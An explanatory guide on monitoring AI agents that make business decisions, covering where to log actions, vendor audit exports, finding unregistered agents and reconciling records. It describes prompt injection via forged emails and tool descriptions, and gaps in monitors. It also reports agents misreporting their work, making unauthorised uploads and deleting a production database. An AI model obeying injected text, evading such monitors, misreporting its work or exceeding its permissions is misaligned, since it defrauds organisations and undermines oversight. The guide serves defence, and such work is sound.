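# Monitoring AI-driven business decisions: what to log and how to detect unauthorised AI actions

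## What is monitored, and what ordinary application monitoring misses

Monitoring AI-driven business decisions means recording what an AI system decided or did inside an organisation, and searching those records for actions that should not have happened. Companies now let AI systems approve payments, grant access, change configurations, merge code and answer customers. The output often takes effect before anyone has looked at it, and the record may be the only way to find out later what happened. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, defines monitoring broadly, as any measurement or information gathering once a system is in at least partial use. A business that hands decisions to software mostly needs to know two narrower things: whether anyone authorised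 a given action, and whether the decision, authorised or not, left the organisation easier to harm.

### Scoring models and agents

Two kinds of AI system make such decisions. The first, a scoring model, takes the facts of one case and returns a number or a category, and an ordinary program acts on the result. For example, a bank's fraud model might give a payment a score of 0.93, and the payment program would hold it because the score is above 0.90. The model affects the decision only through this single output, so oversight of these systems concentrated on whether the output was correct, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes. Someone checking the decision later needs to know the input, the score and what the program did with it.

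An agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it take steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The model is usually a large language model, which takes in and produces text and cannot access a database by itself. It writes a structured request, called a tool call, to use a function or outside system. The program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing its next request. This continues until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the harness stops it. A session is everything the agent does on one assigned task, from instruction to result. Agents can also start other agents, so authority may pass from a person through several agents before it reaches the system being changed. This path is called the delegation chain.

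Of the two kinds of system, agents are much harder to monitor. They take more steps that need recording, and their own accounts of those steps are weak evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites work in which agents gave reasons that had not driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. The two kinds of system can also be combined. An agent that handles payments may call a fraud model as a tool, and a mistaken score then becomes one input to a longer chain of decisions.

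### The equipment most companies already have

A log is a series of time-stamped entries that a program writes as events happen. A metric is a number that software measures repeatedly, such as failed requests per minute. A trace links the records of each step in one piece of work; for an agent, it records the steps of a session in order. A security event platform (SIEM, short for security information and event management) collects logs from many systems, checks them against rules and raises alerts.

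Many companies also use application performance monitoring products such as Datadog, New Relic and Prometheus. These track processor use, memory, network delay and the share of requests between programs that succeed, and they can follow a request through a chain of services with millisecond precision. Newer products such as LangSmith store the input and output text of every model call. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026), which gives this inventory, argues that both kinds of product collect data well but do not show whether the model's behaviour made sense. It concludes that this requires an entirely new evaluation framework. The paper proposes its own framework, so that conclusion deserves some caution, but the observation about what infrastructure metrics measure is sound regardless.

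### A purchasing agent

A company might use an AI purchasing agent that can read the accounts mailbox, look up purchase orders, edit supplier records and approve invoices of up to £50,000. Each morning, a scheduling program gives it the same task of processing the invoices that came in overnight. One email contains a £48,000 invoice from a regular supplier and a note that the supplier has moved to a new bank. The agent checks the invoice against the purchase order, and the quantities and prices match. It uses the supplier-record tool to replace the old account number with the one in the email, then calls the approval tool. The supplier database and the payment service both return success codes, and the agent closes the session with a message that it has processed the invoice.

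None of this would stand out on a dashboard, because both requests came from a known account with permission to make them and finished in the usual time without an error. Yet the money is on its way to a bank account that nobody has confirmed belongs to the supplier. If someone forged the note, the company has paid a thief. Accounting departments guard against this with human staff by forbidding the same clerk to change a supplier's bank details and release the payment.

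The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* contains a similar scenario. The directorate wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* dates it 1 May 2026 and calls it the first guidance specifically on agentic AI from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of those five countries.

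In the agencies' scenario, an organisation deploys an agent to manage procurement approvals and vendor communications. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to gain the agent's privileges. The attacker can now modify contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", meaning that someone with little authority gets a trusted party with more authority to act for them. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted identity carried out the actions, and the organisation detects the compromise late.

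The agencies made this scenario up to illustrate a risk, so it doesn't show how often such a thing happens. Every entry in the payment log could be accurate, because the agent did approve the payment and had permission to do so. But an investigator with only that log could not tell who or what prompted the approval.

### What counts as unauthorised

"Unauthorised" has three senses for an agent, and the purchasing agent can supply an example of each.

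The simplest kind of unauthorised action is one outside the agent's permissions. For example, an agent with a £50,000 limit might try to approve an £80,000 invoice. Normally the payment service refuses and returns an error, which conventional monitoring picks up. But the company may have written the limit into a policy and never set it in the software. Or the software may check the agent's permissions only when it starts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about this design fault because an attacker can exploit the outdated permissions. In either case the approval goes through without an error, and the company can detect it only by comparing it with the limit it meant to impose.

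An agent can also act outside its assigned task while staying within its permissions. Suppose the agent, while processing the overnight invoices, finds an old account number in another supplier's record and replaces it with one from a document in a shared folder. Nobody asked for the change, but no access control stops it because the agent may edit any supplier record. Such actions can do far more damage than a wrong account number. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May 2026 an agent at the software company PocketOS deleted a production database during a routine task, using what the chief executive described as blanket permission to run deletion commands.

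*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), US guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator imposed to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight. Its examples include unauthorised financial transactions. The practices are chiefly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies add that deployers may find some of them applicable. The agencies also ask operators to give agents instructions that clearly identify the task and its bounds. Without a written task, operators have nothing to compare an agent's actions with. For example, the instruction "Process the overnight invoices" doesn't specify whether the agent may change a supplier's bank details.

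Finally, an agent can complete a prohibited sequence of permitted steps, as in the case of the castings supplier. The agent is allowed to change bank details and to approve an invoice for £48,000, and its instructions could reasonably be read to cover both. The company objects to the agent doing both for the same supplier with no second person involved. A monitoring system has to connect the two events before it can apply any rule about sequences.

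A company needs a wider definition than the US agencies use, one that includes actions instructed by an adversary. If the forged email contained text ordering the agent to change the account number, NIST, NSA and CISA would count the change as instructed and would not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. That suits their purpose of identifying cases where agents depart from their operators' intentions unprompted. But nobody with authority over the pump company's supplier records asked for the change, so for the company it is unauthorised whatever the cause. The cause matters afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to fix the agent's instructions or pursue an attacker.

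A security exposure is a state of the organisation's systems, data or accounts that makes harm easier, and an authorised decision can create one. Suppose the finance manager, who has the authority, tells the purchasing agent to switch off telephone confirmation of new bank details until the end of the quarter. Once the agent does this, anyone who can send a convincing email can redirect a payment until somebody switches confirmation back on. A search for unauthorised actions would not find this exposure. An unauthorised action can also leave no exposure. If the agent approves a genuine £80,000 invoice in breach of its limit, the right supplier still receives the right amount, and no weakness remains in the systems once someone has corrected the limit. To find exposures, a company has to inspect the state of its systems as well as its agents' actions.

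### Where conventional monitoring falls short

The table sets conventional application monitoring beside what AI decisions require.

| Point of comparison | Conventional application | AI system making decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A successful response | Usually means the program followed its code | Means the tool ran; the decision may still be wrong |
| The same input again | Same steps, if stored data and settings are the same | Possibly different actions |
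| Text the system reads | Data, unless a flaw lets it run as code | Can act as an instruction |
| The acting identity | A user, or a service account with a fixed job | Often an account borrowed from a person |
| The unit to examine | The request | The session |
| What changes behaviour | Mostly code releases and configuration changes | Also a new model, prompt, tool description or data source |

The purchasing agent example showed that a successful response can carry a wrong decision. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) notes that errors in applications built from small connected services are typically explicit and come with error codes, whereas an agent can depart from its intended behaviour without producing a clear error signal. Adding a second monitor does not necessarily help. *AgentSight* (2025) describes an agent that runs a script. A monitor inside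 the application records the agent's reasoning and a successful tool call, but not everything the script did. A monitor on the operating system records the script's effects, such as a process writing to a file, but not their purpose. Someone reading only one of these records may be unable to tell a harmless operation from a disastrous one.

Tests of the final result have the same weakness. *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that an agent can pass every one of them and still have done something unrelated to its task along the way. Its example is an agent that uploaded data to a public website, without authorisation, just to get a link it could cite. Ordinary business software also returns success codes for wrong results, as when a tax program uses the wrong rate. But that program makes the same error on every matching invoice, and an engineer can find the line of code responsible, whereas an agent's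 error may occur only once.

An agent may act differently when given the same prompt twice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners attribute this to randomness in how models produce text, differences in the other information the model has at the time, and changes in its surroundings. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that agents cannot be tested as deterministic systems because of how they are designed, and that better testing will not change this. If an investigator gives the pump company's agent the castings email again on Friday, the agent may ask a human to confirm the new account, but that would not show what it did on Tuesday.

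The company can still reconstruct what happened on Tuesday from the data it stored at the time. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey of how organisations run agents, recommends collecting model data and checkpoints (saved states of the system) in addition to the usual metrics, logs and traces. It notes that recorded data can often be used to reproduce an agent system's state at a given moment, more easily than in traditional software built from small services. In coding agents, the revisions in a code repository already serve as checkpoints. Investigators can use a restored state to see what information the agent had when it acted, although rerunning the agent from that state may produce a different action.

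Most programs treat an email as data to store, search or forward, and its text can't control the program unless a flaw lets an attacker inject code. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the email's contents as text in the same context, and it may follow either. Security engineers call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection. The Five Eyes guidance gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden instructions cause an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Attackers can also exploit tools, because a tool can return arbitrary text to the model and models choose tools partly by reading their descriptions. According to the agencies, models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

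The text an agent read can explain its actions, so it becomes evidence, as it seldom is in a conventional investigation. A database entry may record that an account number changed at 07:04, but the reason may be in a sentence on the second page of an attachment the agent read. If the company kept the tool call but discarded the attachment, it probably cannot explain why the agent made the change.

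Identity is an older problem. Many agents act through the login of the employee who started them, or through a service account that several programs share. The supplier database then attributes the purchasing agent's 07:04 change to "j.morris", although J. Morris was asleep at the time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to give each agent its own cryptographic identity, and warn that attackers can steal keys that are poorly protected, shared among agents or left unchanged for long periods. A separate identity would show that the purchasing agent made the change, but not on whose behalf. For that, the company needs the delegation chain, which was missing from the legitimate-looking logs in the procurement scenario.

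Practice for identifying AI agents is still unsettled. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper that NIST's cybersecurity centre released in February 2026. Drawing on the public comments, NIST later wrote that many of the identity problems with agents have troubled identity management for decades, and that existing standards are the place to start. Participants in the workshops behind NIST AI 800-4 did raise one newer difficulty, that identifiers for agents are neither standardised nor mature, which makes it hard to trace unexpected activity to a particular agent.

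Conventional monitoring can usually judge each request on its own, as fast or slow, accepted or refused, but an agent's steps often make sense only when read together. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes failures in which each decision is reasonable locally but the combined outcome is bad. It adds that a continuously running agent acts between human observations, so people may notice a problem long after the decisions that led to it. For a similar reason, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* says explanations should cover the full sequence of an agent's actions, including why it called on another agent, involved a human or changed its approach after a failure.

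The session is therefore the natural unit to review, but some problems span more than one session. If the purchasing agent changes the account number on Monday and approves the invoice on Thursday, the two steps fall into separate sessions, and a reviewer who reads each one in full will find neither objectionable. To catch this, the company also has to link sessions by supplier. Problems are harder to trace when several agents are involved. The Five Eyes guidance describes a group of agents that approve payments or update records together, with planning, retrieval and execution divided among them. When the result is wrong, fragmented logs and opaque reasoning make it hard to tell which component was responsible.

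The last row of the table concerns change. When a conventional application starts to misbehave, the deployment history usually shows what caused it. An agent can start behaving differently without any code release. The vendor may have replaced the underlying model, a manager may have added a sentence to the prompt asking for faster payment of small suppliers, the owner of an outside tool may have rewritten its description, or the supplier directory that the agent consults may have changed. Participants in the NIST workshops complained of having to adapt to rapid vendor releases and check that new features complied with policy before use. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* concludes that certifying an agent once is not enough. A practical way to monitor these changes is to treat each one as a release and log which versions were in use during each session. Without these records, the team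 can see when the agent's behaviour changed but has no explanation for it.

### What carries over unchanged

The Five Eyes agencies recommend handling AI security, agents included, within established cyber security frameworks, because AI systems run on software and hardware, operate over networks and face many of the same threats as other IT. An organisation therefore doesn't need a separate security department for AI. The agencies' prerequisites for deploying any agent are mostly familiar security measures, including strong authentication, the least access necessary for each role, credentials that expire when the job ends, checks on third-party components and a regularly tested incident response plan. The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, a description that hardly fits an agent that can redirect and release payments.

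In later US guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA take the same approach, tying their practices for control incidents to NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework, control by control, and to NIST's incident response guide. They distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. One can cause the other, as when an agent breaks into a third party's system without being directed to, but either can happen alone.

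Existing security tools can also track tokens, the small units of text in which providers meter a model's work. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports that agencies from the same five countries have suggested sending figures on token use to security event platforms. An unusual spike may be a sign that someone is extracting data. This check would probably miss the purchasing agent's action, since changing one account number uses very few tokens.

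Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) accepts that detective controls are a core element of current incident response frameworks, including NIST's guide, but finds that they do not adequately address situations peculiar to AI, such as decision rationales that nobody can observe and abnormal behaviour that nobody can control. An organisation that cannot tell how far an incident reaches may suspend far more of its systems than necessary. The institute proposes evaluating AI systems on observability and on controllability, meaning how well an organisation can contain them.

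The two positions are closer than they look, because the Five Eyes agencies concede that governance designed for people does not always translate to agents and that security tools for agents have gaps. Both positions are expert judgements, and neither rests on a measured comparison between organisations that extended their old frameworks and organisations that built new ones. At the pump company, the database's audit trail, the payment service's log, the security event platform and the rule against one party both changing an account and paying into it all predate the agent and remain useful. The company lacks the information that explains the agent's decision: the task it had, the email it read, the version of the prompt, and a link between these and the two successful requests.

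### What practitioners told NIST

NIST AI 800-4 is the fullest survey so far of what people who monitor AI systems find difficult. Rao and colleagues first drafted a set of monitoring categories from 23 papers, with some help from three language models. They then held three virtual workshops in April and May 2025: one for federal staff (33 attendees), one for outside specialists (26) and one for NIST's AI Consortium (157). The report gives total participation as over 250, although these figures add up to 216. They also expanded the literature review to 87 papers, with a cut-off of June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, working from notes because nobody recorded the sessions.

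They arrived at six categories of monitoring:

- Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- Operational: does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: is it transparent to the people who use it, and are its outputs good?
- Security: is it secure against attack and misuse?
- Compliance: does it adhere to the relevant laws, standards and controls?
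- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

Conventional application monitoring covers operations well and the other categories only in part. Unauthorised actions have no category of their own. If a forged email leads the purchasing agent to make a payment, the incident belongs under security. If the agent makes the same payment without an attacker involved, it fits better under compliance, as the breach of an internal control, or under functionality, if the agent misread its task. Because the categories overlap, a company that gives each one to a different team should decide in advance who investigates a payment that could belong to three of them.

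Practitioners have no agreed standard for what to monitor. One attendee said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and the same complaint appeared in the literature. Others described difficulty logging across distributed infrastructure, where no single component holds the whole record. Some wanted agreed thresholds for how far a system may deviate from its baseline (the statistical description of its normal behaviour) before someone must act. Some did not know what their organisation planned to do after detecting an anomaly. Cost was also a concern, particularly for long agent tasks, as was privacy, because the logs needed to review a system may contain personal information.

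These are opinions from people who chose or were invited to attend, so they show which difficulties practitioners recognise but not how common each one is. They also date from the first half of 2025, and companies have given agents much more to do since then. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's March 2026 summary, describes AI monitoring as vast and fragmented, despite the long history of monitoring in cybersecurity.

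The Five Eyes guidance, published two months later, partly answers this. It tells operators to monitor all of an agent's operations, including its internal processes, and not just its inputs and outputs. It also tells them to log changes of identity and privilege, record which tools the agent used and what information it retrieved, and flag discrepancies between the agent's stated plans and its actions. The agencies admit that comprehensive agent logs grow very large and that much of the content is repetitive or irrelevant to oversight. They advise using storage-efficient methods that lose no critical information, but leave each operator to decide which information is critical.

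## Where to record AI actions

An operator has to decide which information about an agent is critical and where to collect it. A recording point is a place in the system where software can observe and log AI actions. The purchasing agent's work on the castings invoice could pass through five of them: the connection to the model, a gateway in front of the tools, the harness, the operating system of the machine running the harness, and the supplier database and payment service. A log at each point would record the agent's change of bank details and its £48,000 approval differently.

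### The connection to the model

A company can record the traffic between the harness and the model by routing it through a proxy, a program that forwards messages, or by turning on the provider's logging. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* recommends provider logging for Azure OpenAI, its service for running OpenAI's models, so that the customer keeps prompts, outputs, token counts and content filter results.

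For the castings invoice, this log would contain the agent's instructions, the email with the new account number, both tool calls and the success messages that came back. It gives the fullest record of what the model had read before it requested the change. However, it doesn't prove that either step happened. The harness might have refused a request or carried it out twice. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* similarly warns that the transcripts the company records as requests reach its servers leave out anything that happened on the user's device and never reached the model.

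Recording here takes little setup, and Anthropic's version needs no software on the device. Storage and privacy are bigger burdens. Harnesses commonly resend earlier text with each request, so the log stores the same text repeatedly. The log also contains whatever was in the mailbox. Anthropic does not mask passwords or personal data in its transcripts and tells customers to treat the transcripts as sensitive.

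### The gateway in front of the tools

A gateway is a program between the harness and the tools that passes on tool calls and can log or refuse them. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), a study of where to place controls on agents, notes that a gateway can inspect the full content of the calls that pass through it and picks up little unrelated activity.

At the pump company, the gateway log would have two short entries. One would show the supplier and the new account number, and the other would show the invoice and the amount. If several agents share the gateway, their entries all have the same format. The email would be missing unless the agent also read the mailbox through the gateway and the gateway stored what tools return. If an engineer had connected the payment service directly to the harness to save time, the approval would be missing too.

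The main drawback is that someone has to route every tool through the gateway, including tools that staff add later. Someone also has to keep the gateway running, because the agent can't work without it.

### The harness

The harness handles both the model's requests and the results, so its log can connect the two steps to the task of processing the overnight invoices. According to OpenAI (2026), the harness of its coding agent, Codex, can export logs of the user's prompts, decisions to approve or refuse tool calls, the results of tool calls, and network connections that the harness allowed or blocked. OpenAI's security staff use these logs together with conventional ones. When security software on a laptop flags unusual activity by Codex, they use the harness log to help work out what the user had asked for.

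A harness log covers only what the harness handles, so it can miss the effects of a script that the agent runs, as in the *AgentSight* example. The log is also only as reliable as the harness, and an attacker who controls the machine running the harness may be able to alter the log.

Most of the work is configuration, which companies can easily miss. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, exports no events until an administrator sets a destination for them, according to the company's documentation. Administrators can set the destination centrally for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code ignores such settings when they come from a code repository, so a repository can't redirect the logs.

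### The operating system

The kernel, the core of an operating system, handles every request to start a program, open a file or connect to a network. In Linux, a facility called eBPF lets small monitoring programs run inside the kernel and report these requests.

For the castings invoice, a kernel log would show that the harness connected to the supplier database at 07:04 and then to the payment service. It would not include the account number or the amount, because kernel events record file paths and network addresses but not the content of messages. They also don't identify the session or the tool, and they are mixed with events from every other program on the machine.

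This is also the hardest recording point to run. The company has to install the monitor on the agent's machine, and the monitor has to work with that machine's kernel. When Toyoda and colleagues tested a kernel product called ActPlane, it loaded on one Linux kernel version and failed on two others. The extra evidence may not justify this work for an agent with a few fixed tools. It is much more useful for a coding agent, which can run commands that nobody listed in advance.

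### The system acted on

The supplier database and the payment service keep their own logs, which are the best evidence of what changed. If the database's audit trail is complete and shows no change to the castings supplier's account, then the account wasn't changed, even if the agent reported that it was. These logs also cover changes by agents that the company doesn't know about. But they don't include the email or the task, and they may record the agent's change under an employee's login, such as "j.morris".

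The company already pays for most of this logging. It may still have to switch on detailed auditing, because some business systems by default log that someone edited a record but not the old and new values. Each system also has its own log format, so combining the logs takes a lot of work.

In an office suite, one vendor may both run the AI system and store the documents it works on, so a single log entry can describe both. Audit records for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, list the files and emails it used to answer a request. According to Microsoft, the records can also show whether Copilot read, created or modified each item, whether the attempt succeeded, and whether the software detected a prompt injection in the item.

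### How much each position covers

Toyoda and colleagues compare these positions most directly. They list 15 kinds of action path (ways a model's decision can take effect) and eight placements for a control, from no control to the kernel. A path counts as "checked" if it crosses the point where the control sits. The study concerns controls that decide whether an action may go ahead, but the number of paths checked at each placement also matters for logging, because a program can't log an action that never reaches it.

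The table gives the results of their design analysis for four placements.

| Placement | Paths checked, of 15 | What it can inspect | Unrelated activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tool gateway | 1 | Full content of tool calls | Low |
| Gateway with every tool server behind it | 3 | Full content of tool calls | Low |
| Harness permissions | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session | Low |
| Kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses, process history | High |

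Recording in the kernel covers the most paths but gives the least information about what an action meant. Every placement outside the kernel misses the same five of the 15 paths, so combining those placements still leaves gaps. Adding a gateway to harness permissions, for example, only gives an investigator more detail about paths that were already covered. Most of the products the study classified use the placements with narrower coverage.

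The study also ran tests, but they covered only four of the 15 paths, so most of the counts in the table come from analysis alone. The tests replayed a fixed script of 15 actions, with no model involved, and used a separate kernel sensor to determine what actually happened. The results matched the analysis, and a plain gateway gave the same counts with two different harnesses.

The kernel product, ActPlane, was the exception to the high count. It checked seven of the 15 actions, because in practice a product catches only the kernel events that its developers have written code to intercept. Harness permissions combined with a gateway also checked seven. The published results imply that these were seven different actions, so adding ActPlane would have brought the total to 14, although the researchers never ran all three together. "Checked" means only that the control had a chance to examine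 the action. The study did not measure whether controls make good decisions or withstand an attacker.

For the purchasing agent, the harness log and the logs of the two target systems are the sensible place to start, because together they contain the reason for each step and its effect. A gateway is worth adding once several agents share the same tools, and a kernel monitor once an agent can run its own code.

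### Agents that a vendor hosts

If the agent runs on a vendor's computers, the customer can't install a kernel monitor and usually can't change the harness. The customer has to rely on logs from its own systems and whatever the vendor exports. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all offer exports for compliance and security teams, but the contents differ.

| | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
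| Export | Purview audit log | Compliance Logs Platform | Compliance API |
| Text of prompts and responses | Not in the audit log, which holds identifiers; a separate product tries to retrieve the text | Yes, for Codex | Yes, with tool calls and the text of their results |
| Examples of stated exclusions | Some channels through which people use Copilot Studio agents | Codex use with an API key; the Atlas browser as of July 2026 | Claude Code with an API key, through other cloud providers, or in Anthropic's cloud |

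Microsoft's audit log gives the most detail about documents and the least about conversations. A Copilot entry can name the user, the agent and its version, the model and the resources used. For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom agents, the entry includes a thread identifier that leads to the stored conversation. Microsoft records these events only for users with a Microsoft 365 licence, and doesn't offer the logging on its US government (FedRAMP) service. Some channels are also excluded, but the page that describes these limits doesn't list them, so a customer would have to test its own. Microsoft keeps Copilot audit logs for 180 days by default, though the period depends on the licence.

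According to an older Microsoft training page, the log also does not identify the user's device or cover Copilot in Teams meetings when transcripts are off. These gaps may have since closed, because the page also lists administrators' changes as missing from the log, while Microsoft's newer documentation lists them as included.

Audit logs can also have gaps that their documentation doesn't mention. In 2025, security researchers reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot could sometimes summarise a document without recording that it had opened the file. Microsoft reportedly fixed the fault, but a missing entry from that period may not prove that nobody used Copilot to read a file.

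OpenAI's export covers Codex prompts and responses along with the user, time, model and token count, according to OpenAI's *Governance*. In December 2025 OpenAI moved its compliance exports to log files that appear within minutes and that nobody can alter after publication. The export excludes Codex use with an API key, the credential that programs use in place of a person's login. OpenAI forces its own staff to sign in to Codex through ChatGPT, which puts their activity in the export. As of July 2026, according to OpenAI, the export did not cover its Atlas browser, which can also act as an agent.

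Anthropic gives the most detail about what its transcripts leave out. They omit the model's reasoning, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), tool definitions, images and PDFs. If the castings supplier's note had arrived as a PDF, the transcript might show a placeholder instead of the new account number. Transcripts also cut off tool inputs and results at 10,000 bytes unless the customer asks for more. For a scheduled task in the cloud, the record can identify the agent and the person who started the run, but it has no field for the task's name.

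Anthropic keeps transcripts from users' machines for six years unless the customer sets another period or has turned on Anthropic's settings for US health data. Sessions under a zero-retention agreement do not appear in the Compliance API export. The export's coverage also changes. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced that the export had begun to include sessions from those two products, so an organisation that checked before then would not have found them.

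Much of this coverage applies to employees using the vendor's own applications, but the pump company might have built its agent by calling a model directly from its own harness. For agents built this way on Anthropic's developer platform, the export includes logins and administrative changes but not exchanges with the model, according to Anthropic's *Audit della Piattaforma Claude per la conformità API*. Enkrypt AI reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise logs also exclude applications that customers build on the API, though it sells monitoring for those applications and so has an interest in pointing out the gap. Microsoft includes custom Copilot Studio agents in its standard audit log. A company that runs its own harness with Anthropic's or OpenAI's models should assume that it has to do its own logging.

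A company buying a hosted purchasing agent should ask the vendor about these points before signing, especially whether the export includes full tool arguments and attachments. It can test the answer by giving the agent a task with known steps and checking that the export records each one.

### Finding agents nobody registered

None of these recording points helps with an agent that the security team doesn't know about. Suppose a warehouse manager at the pump company builds an agent to answer suppliers' questions and connects it to the supplier database with her own login. Nobody chose a recording point for it, and its changes appear under her name. To find it, the company can look for the traces that agents leave when somebody creates, connects or pays for them.

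Access grants are a good place to start. If the manager used Copilot Studio, Microsoft's audit log would show, as separate events, that she created the agent, published it and shared it with colleagues. Anthropic logs the creation of API keys and administrators' decisions on requests to connect Claude to other systems. The company can also list every account and key that can write to an important system, such as the supplier database, and ask who uses each one and for what. This would find a service account that someone created for an agent, but it would probably miss the warehouse manager's agent because she is supposed to have access.

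Outbound network traffic can reveal agents that never received their own grant. A machine that contacts a model provider every few minutes through the night is probably running a program. Microsoft recommends sending network traffic logs to the security event platform to reveal AI services that staff use without approval. Its audit system can also record use of other companies' AI applications, but customers have to turn the feature on and pay for those records by volume. Traffic logs work poorly for agents in a vendor's cloud, since their connections to the model never cross the company's network. The logs also don't easily distinguish an unknown agent from a known one that uses the same provider.

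Spending records are the remaining way to find unregistered AI use. OpenAI's reports for Codex give daily totals of credits and can break usage down by user, and Anthropic's *Compliance API* points to separate interfaces for usage and cost. If a department's model spending doubles without a registered project, an agent may be the cause. Expense claims can reveal subscriptions on personal cards. However, free tools and AI features bundled into existing software add nothing to the bill, and an agent that processes a few dozen invoices a day costs too little to stand out.

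Each search method misses some agents, but the team can usually confirm a match from one method with another. The team should list the agents it finds in an inventory that records each agent's owner and purpose, the accounts it uses, the systems it can change and the recording points that cover it. A blank entry for recording points then shows that an agent isn't covered. The team has to repeat the search because anyone with the right licence can build another agent at any time.

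### Joining and reconciling the records

When several points record AI actions, an investigator has to work out which entries describe the same action. The simplest method is to give each session and each tool call an identifier and send it with every request. The harness should assign these identifiers, because a model can write a false one. In the *guardscope* tests, each control copied the identifiers from the requests into its own log. The controls had no advance list of identifiers, so the researchers could detect invented ones.

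Suppose the pump company has given the purchasing agent its own account and adopted such identifiers. The castings invoice might then leave these entries:

| Time | Recording point | Entry | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:03:52 | Harness | Agent opens the castings supplier's email | Session 2217, call 8 |
| 07:04:10 | Gateway | Request to change the supplier's account number | Session 2217, call 9 |
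| 07:04:11 | Supplier database | Account number changed | Call 9 |
| 07:04:31 | Gateway | Request to approve the £48,000 invoice | Session 2217, call 10 |
| 07:04:32 | Payment service | Invoice approved | None |

The first four rows join automatically. The payment service has nowhere to store an identifier, so the investigator has to match its entry by invoice number, amount and time. This works for a £48,000 invoice with its own number, but less well for hundreds of small, similar updates. Older business systems often lack a field for an identifier, and adding one may be the most expensive part of the work.

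Besides joining the records to explain a known action, a company can reconcile them to find actions that nobody knew about. Accountants compare a company's cash book with its bank statement because the bank's record is independent of the bookkeeper, and the same reasoning applies to an AI agent's records. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security company NormCyber, says companies should never use an agent's own account of its work as the record and should check outcomes against logs that the agent can't alter.

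The company should compare the records in both directions. If the agent's log contains a change that the database lacks, the call may have failed or the agent may have reported something it never did. The opposite mismatch is more worrying. If the database shows twelve changes of bank details under the agent's account on Wednesday and the harness recorded eleven, the extra change could mean that the harness failed to record one, somebody else used the agent's password, or the agent acted outside the recording points. This comparison only works if the agent has its own account, because an extra change in an account shared with J. Morris might be hers.

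Toyoda and colleagues applied the same principle in their tests. They checked each control's log against the kernel sensor's record. If the sensor had recorded an event of a kind that the control should have seen, but the control had not logged it, they counted this as a finding. They accepted a control's report that it had blocked an action only if the kernel record contained no sign of the action. For the pump company, the database and the payment service would serve the same purpose as the sensor.

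Timing causes most of the harmless mismatches. Clocks on different machines differ by a few seconds, and vendor exports arrive late. Anthropic's sessions typically appear within minutes, but the company warns that a collection program that requests only sessions updated since its last run can permanently miss one that was still being processed. It advises setting the start time of each request to a few minutes before the previous run began, then removing duplicates by identifier.

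A recording point can also stop working without anyone noticing. Before each test, *guardscope* sent an action that the control had to refuse, and continued only when the refusal appeared in the log. The pump company could similarly have the agent change a dummy supplier's account number each morning, then check that the harness, the gateway and the database all recorded the change.

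## What each record must contain

The joined entries for session 2217 show that the purchasing agent changed the castings supplier's account number at 07:04, but not whether its task covered the change, where the new number came from or whether anyone agreed to it. To answer those questions, the company needs a decision record, a log entry that states what the system decided, on whose authority, from which inputs and with what effect.

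A decision record is worthwhile when an agent's step changes something outside the session, such as a supplier's details, a payment or someone's access. Most steps, such as opening an email or looking up a purchase order, need only an ordinary line in the trace.

### The fields and the questions they answer

| Group | Question | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent acted, and for whom? | Agent, account used, owner, delegation chain |
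| Authority | What could it do at that moment, and what was its task? | Permissions and limits in force, text of the task |
| Inputs | What had it read, and where did that come from? | Messages and documents, origin of each |
| Versions | Which software produced the decision? | Model, prompt, tool descriptions, policy |
| Action | What exactly did it request? | Tool, full arguments |
| Result | What did the tool return? | Response or error |
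| Approvals | Who or what agreed to it or blocked it? | Approver, refusals, retries |
| Effect | What changed in the target system? | Old and new values, the system's own log entry |

Each record also needs the session and call identifiers, and the times of the request and the effect.

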